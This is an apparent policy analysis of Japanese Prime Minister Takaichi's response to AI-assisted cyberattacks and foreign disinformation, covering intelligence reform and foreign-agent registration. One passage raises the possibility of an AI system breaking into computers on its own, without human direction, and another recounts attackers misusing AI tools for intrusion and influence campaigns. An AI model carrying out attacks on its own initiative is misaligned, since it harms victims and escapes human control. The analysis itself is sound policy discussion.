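The public evidence that the attacks used AI is weaker than many news reports suggested by calling them "AI-powered". According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026), the National Cybersecurity Office wrote in a document of 26 October that attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in. Nippon.com reports only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI. Neither source gives a count of confirmed cases.

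The most specific claim came from GMO's information security arm, which said attackers had used Artex, a Chinese AI tool, in several recent hacks of Japanese companies, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*. The tool's developer says it designed Artex to help organizations test their own defenses. That is plausible, but as with Mythos, attackers can use the same tool to find weak points. GMO's security arm has relevant expertise, but it belongs to a group that sells security services and was itself a victim. Its finding covers only several of the hundreds of reported breaches.

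Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI attributed many of the attacks to prominent Russian-speaking criminal groups such as LockBit and Qilin, according to *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026). He said the groups were suspected of working with North Korean hackers in some cases. Other experts told the reporters that AI agents and freely available hacking tools had made it easier for such groups to exploit Japan's outdated systems and overcome the language barrier. AI may have made a particular difference in Japan partly because foreign gangs that once struggled to write convincing emails in Japanese or understand stolen files can now do both with a chatbot.

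In *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (2026), Paganini finds that AI helped hackers expand their operations, but that old systems and weak security remained key. The Japanese government also acknowledged in its November cybersecurity package that basic measures had been inadequate in many of the recent breaches, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026).

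Takaichi's account mostly fits this evidence, partly because her claims were weaker than those in the headlines. In her remarks on 26 October, she mentioned AI only as a tool for defenders. On 6 November she said the government had to keep up with the speed of cyberattacks in the AI era, according to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office. ABC News paraphrased this as "the era of AI-generated attacks", which is a stronger claim. If attacks move faster, officials have less time to warn other targets, which supports her request for same-day reports from infrastructure operators. But faster reporting will not fix security flaws that companies have left unfixed for years, and those seem to have mattered at least as much.

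### Misuse of AI, or AI acting alone?

In these remarks, Takaichi described AI as something that strengthens human attackers or helps defenders. She did not say that an AI system might break into computers without anyone directing it to. Matsumoto's warning that Mythos must not fall into the wrong hands was also about misuse by people.

Her party came closer to the subject in an annex to its May proposal, which covers the threat from "highly autonomous AI". The party wrote that generative AI could already automate most of the steps in an attack. "Autonomous" here means that a person chooses the goal and the AI carries out the steps. The party worried mainly that such attacks would be faster and larger, and it aimed its remedies, such as patching and early access to new models, at human adversaries. These remedies would also help against an AI system acting on its own, because it would still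 need a way in. But neither Takaichi nor the party proposed a way to detect or stop such a system at its source, for example through rules for the companies that run it.

### Can Japan deter automated attackers?

Tsuchiya, a professor at Keio University, argues that AI makes deterrence harder. Deterrence means persuading attackers that they would lose more than they gain. When software carries out most of an attack, a failed attempt takes little effort and the attacker can try again. AI also allows less skilled people to attack, so the authorities have more suspects to identify and threaten with punishment.

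This weakens the case for access and neutralization as a deterrent. An attacker can rent a new server in minutes, and an automated system can set it up without waiting for a person. The police normally need approval before they access a server abroad, and even in urgent cases they are unlikely to keep up with an attacker who has prepared dozens of replacements. The power is also of limited use after a data theft, the main kind of damage in autumn 2026, because deleting the files from one server does not remove other copies.

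Disabling a server can still be worthwhile when it is hard to replace. Malware hidden in a power company's network may depend on instructions from a few servers, and disabling them could cut the attackers off long enough for the company to remove the malware. Investigators may also find evidence on a server that identifies other victims. The LDP took roughly this view of access and neutralization in its May proposal, which listed it among several ways to repeatedly impose burdens on attackers, along with taking down their infrastructure and publicly naming those responsible. The party also wanted better defenses.

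Those defenses deter attackers in a different way, since an attacker gains little from thousands of low-effort attempts if nearly all of them fail. After his October meeting with Takaichi, Taira told reporters that he hoped Japan would soon have a system in which AI defends autonomously. Such a system could block traffic or install patches on Japanese networks within seconds. It could not lawfully disable a server abroad by itself, because the 2025 law gives that power only to police officers and soldiers.

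## How does she treat disinformation and foreign influence?

Takaichi treats disinformation, or deliberately spread falsehoods, as a security threat and largely as a job for the intelligence services. She delivered *Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae to the 221st Session* (2026) on 20 February, twelve days after she won a general election. In it, she said security was expanding into new areas such as cyberspace and "the cognitive domain", meaning what people believe and how they decide. She also promised better systems to prevent "undue foreign interference".

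Foreign interference means covert or deceptive attempts by another state to influence a country's politics, elections or public opinion. Takaichi did not define the term in the speech, but she was more specific on 28 September, at the first meeting of an expert panel on intelligence. According to Newtalk, she listed false information spread to steer public opinion among the threats to Japan, alongside cyberattacks and the theft of advanced technology.

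### Elections in the cybersecurity strategy

Her government's cybersecurity strategy of December 2025 also covers elections. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Seek Steps on Foreign Threats in New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025), the draft strategy named interference in other countries' elections as one aim of state-backed cyberattacks. It separately warned that generative AI was making it easier for foreign countries to manipulate public opinion, which "may affect the foundation of a healthy democracy".

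Cyberattacks and information operations need different defenses. Yamamoto (2026) explains in *サイバー攻撃と複合的脅威* that a cyberattack steals, alters or disables data and machines, while an information operation tries to change how people think and act. The two can occur together. In October 2024, pro-Russian hackers overloaded the LDP's website with traffic on the day a general election campaign officially began, though they did not disrupt the voting.

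The strategy's main tools, such as access and neutralization or faster reporting, suit an attack like that one. They do little against a false post from an ordinary social media account, because posting it requires no hacking.

### The new intelligence bodies

On 24 October 2025, three days after Takaichi took office, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara said she had told him to strengthen the government's intelligence functions, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Seeking to Create New Intelligence Agency* (2025). The cabinet sent an intelligence reform bill to the Diet in March 2026, and the Diet passed it in May with support from the LDP, its coalition partner the Japan Innovation Party, and the opposition Democratic Party for the People.

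The act created the National Intelligence Council, a group of ministers that the prime minister chairs, and the National Intelligence Bureau, which serves it. The bureau replaced a weaker Cabinet office and brings together information from the police, the foreign and defense ministries and the Public Security Intelligence Agency. It launched around the end of July, as Yeung and Asada reported in *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII. Here's why* (2026).

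Masanao Ozaki, a deputy chief cabinet secretary, made the clearest statement that the bureau should deal with disinformation. He told the Diet in April that he expected the bureau to take effective measures against foreign influence operations, which he called a security threat that shook the foundations of democracy, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Diet Begins Substantive Debate on Intelligence Bill* (2026).

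It could most obviously help by working out who is behind a campaign, so that the government can warn voters and social media companies. Its other possible uses are less clear. The Strategist's *Disinformation is Beijing's weapon. Japan needs more than fact-checking to counter it* (2026) notes that Japanese agencies have few powers to block content, punish those who spread it, or publicly blame a foreign state. The Defense Ministry is building AI tools to collect and analyze false information, but Yamamoto found no body with the legal power to remove it. People and companies harmed by disinformation usually have to pursue the matter through the internet provider.

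Takaichi called the act "a first step". The further measures are at different stages:

| Measure | Possible use against disinformation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and Bureau | Combine agencies' information, identify campaigns and coordinate a response | Launched |
| National intelligence strategy | Set medium- and long-term priorities | Expert panel at work; due by spring 2027 |
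| Registration of foreign agents | Require people working for foreign governments to disclose it | Proposed on 26 October; bill possible in 2027 |
| Anti-espionage law | Punish secret work for a foreign state, if the law goes beyond stealing secrets | Under discussion, including criminal penalties |
| Foreign intelligence agency | Gather information abroad about who orders a campaign | Under study |

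*A National Intelligence Strategy for Japan* (Takahata, 2026) reports that the 17-member panel has chosen to start with the strategy and foreign interference. At the panel's second meeting, the government proposed a registration system that would require consultants and others working for foreign governments to disclose their activities. The government hopes to submit a bill to the ordinary Diet session in 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Plans New Laws to Strengthen Intelligence Capabilities*.

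The LDP had asked for mandatory registration in a proposal Takaichi received in March. The Democratic Party for the People had gone further with its own bill, which called for registration and measures against "cognitive warfare" within three years, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Ramps Up Efforts to Enhance Intelligence Capacity* (2026).

Registration would not stop anonymous accounts run from abroad, since their operators would not register. It could have more effect on people in Japan whom a foreign government recruits to spread its message.

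### The campaign that OpenAI found

The best-documented campaign against Takaichi involved an attempt to use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025, shortly before Takaichi became prime minister, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. She had recently criticized the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

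The plan was to spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings and stir up anger over living costs. The operators would also pose as foreign residents and use fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints about her immigration policy. They wanted to shift attention from China to American tariffs, and to post favorable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report clearly about the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without its help. The report claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

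OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes on several platforms, including cartoons labeled as AI-generated that its own models did not appear to have made. Hardly anyone saw them. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four by late November. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, because the user said that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

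This is the strongest evidence of a state operation against Takaichi, because it combines the operators' own plans with posts that match them. The evidence still depends on one company's investigation, and operators writing progress reports for their superiors have reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's later report on China-linked accounts, published in June 2026, concerned debates about AI in the United States.

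### The February 2026 election

Investigators also found suspicious accounts around the general election of 8 February 2026, but the evidence that a state ran them is weaker. The newspaper Nikkei linked about 400 accounts to China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*. The accounts spread hashtags calling her a traitor and demanding her resignation. Many of their posts were about the former Unification Church, a religious group whose ties to the LDP have been controversial since Shinzo Abe's assassination in 2022. X had restricted or frozen more than 40 percent of the accounts by 4 February.

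Japan Nexus Intelligence, a company that analyzes online activity, found a larger group of about 3,000 X accounts, all opened between 19 and 24 January. About 1,000 posted criticism of Takaichi and government policy, and the rest shared it. The Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election* reports that the company noticed awkward Japanese, the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China, and pictures from Chinese state media. These clues suggest that the material came from China, but they do not show who ordered the campaign.

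The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, identified a network of more than 330 accounts aimed at several countries. Part of the network portrayed Takaichi as corrupt and militaristic, using 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) concludes that the network was very likely Chinese, partly because its accounts were most active during Chinese business hours and X's location data placed several in Hong Kong. The Chinese embassy called the analysis groundless.

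The totals may include some of the same accounts, so adding them could count accounts twice. Nikkei thought the effect on the election was limited, and FDD found that most accounts in the network it studied attracted little engagement. The LDP won more than two-thirds of the seats.

Nikkei reported AI-generated videos in the campaign, and Japan Nexus Intelligence found images that seemed to be AI-generated. Takaichi seems to have said little about particular examples. Her spokesperson told Reuters that suspicious foreign accounts active around elections were a threat to national security. In her February speech she promised to tackle the malicious use of AI, but in a passage about crime.

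Evidence of foreign influence in the previous year's upper house election is even less clear. A cybersecurity company found about 9,400 accounts that behaved like bots, according to Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan's Upper House election* (2026). Automated reposting shows that someone is trying to amplify a message, but that could be a Japanese political group or marketing firm.

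Other attempts to influence opinion about Japan are quite open. The Strategist's *Normalising disinformation* describes a shift in 2025 from covert networks toward Chinese state media and diplomats' accounts. These outlets and accounts are already publicly tied to the Chinese government, so registration would add little, and the main response to them is a convincing rebuttal.

### Privacy and surveillance

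Opponents of the intelligence reform fear that the government will use foreign interference as a reason to watch its own citizens. Japan Press Weekly's *LDP proposes strengthening of spying and wiretapping capabilities* (2026) warns that the government wants to legalize more wiretapping and the infiltration of organizations under false identities.

Reporters asked Takaichi about the privacy concerns on 27 May, after the intelligence council act passed. She replied that the act "governs the relationships among administrative agencies" and therefore did not increase the risk to privacy (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Prime Minister Takaichi spoke to the press regarding the act*). Kihara had earlier rejected an opposition request for a privacy clause, arguing that the existing law on personal information was enough.

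Takaichi's answer is reasonable on the question of new collection powers. But information can become more intrusive when agencies combine it, even if each agency collected its share lawfully. The council's remit is also broad. A government official told the Diet that the "emergency situations" it could investigate might include sharp rises in prices and interest rates.

The intelligence act provides for weaker outside supervision than the Active Cyber Defense law, which has an independent commission. It has no provision for the Diet to monitor intelligence work, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan enacts law centralising intelligence gathering amid privacy fears*. JIIA's *Japan's 2026 Intelligence Reform* (2026) notes that the Diet also has no standing committee to do so. Takaichi said the government would run the new bodies in light of resolutions both houses attached to the act,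 but she did not promise a new supervisory body.

### Who would count as a foreign agent?

The planned laws on espionage and foreign agents could affect the public more directly. In April 2026, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International Japan and other groups asked Takaichi not to base restrictions on vague terms such as "espionage", "foreign agent" and "political activity". Human Rights Watch's *Joint Letter to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on Japan's Anti-Espionage Law* (2026) also calls for independent oversight and for the protection of journalists and whistleblowers who disclose information in the public interest.

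The groups worry especially about organizations that receive money from abroad. They cite Georgia, where a 2025 law requires people and organizations to register as "foreign agents" for loosely defined political activities. Those who fail to comply face up to five years in prison. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia's foreign agent law violated freedom of expression and association.

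Supporters can answer that Japan's current law leaves a gap. RUSI's *Re-Establishing Japan's Intelligence Capability* quotes an expert who notes that the secrets law covers only information an agency has designated as secret, and does not criminalize working secretly for a foreign power. The LDP also points to registration systems in the United States and Britain.

The law's scope will depend largely on how it defines who is covered. A law that covers people who act under a foreign government's direction would be fairly narrow, but one that covers anyone working "in the interests of" that government could reach a Japanese activist who opposes military spending for personal reasons.

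The campaigns against Takaichi used immigration, living costs and the LDP's links to the former Unification Church, all subjects on which Japanese voters may legitimately criticize her. A rule against hidden foreign direction, rather than against the messages themselves, would avoid silencing many of her real opponents.

Domestic campaigning can raise similar concerns about manipulation. In *Views on the February 2026 House of Representatives Election and Social Media* (2026), the Japanese civil society group JCA-NET objects to manipulation of public opinion in the election and points to an LDP video that quickly passed 100 million views on YouTube. The view count does not show that the video was deceptive, and even if it was, laws on foreign interference would not apply to a domestic party's video.

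### The 2016 broadcasting dispute

Takaichi's critics have an older reason to worry about political speech. In February 2016, as communications minister, she told the Diet that the government could order a broadcaster off the air for repeatedly failing to be politically fair and ignoring requests to improve. Japan's Broadcasting Act requires political fairness, and the Radio Act lets the minister suspend a station that violates the Broadcasting Act.

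She said she was describing existing law and that the earlier Democratic Party government had interpreted it the same way. She did not expect to use the power herself and said a single program would hardly justify a suspension, but she would not rule out a future minister using it. She never ordered a suspension.

Prominent television journalists protested that the threat alone would make broadcasters cautious. Some constitutional scholars argued that the fairness rule was an ethical standard for broadcasters to apply themselves, and that a minister could not enforce it by closing a station. They objected partly because the minister belongs to the government that broadcasters are supposed to scrutinize.

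The dispute resumed in March 2023, when an opposition lawmaker released ministry documents about 2014 and 2015 discussions of the fairness rule. Takaichi said the parts about her were fabricated. The ministry confirmed that the papers were official documents but said it could not establish whether they were accurate.

Her 2016 position concerned a minister's power to judge what broadcasters say. The registration system her government now proposes would instead require people to disclose whom they work for. A disclosure requirement is easier to reconcile with free speech, as long as the bill does not let officials infer a foreign connection from a person's opinions.
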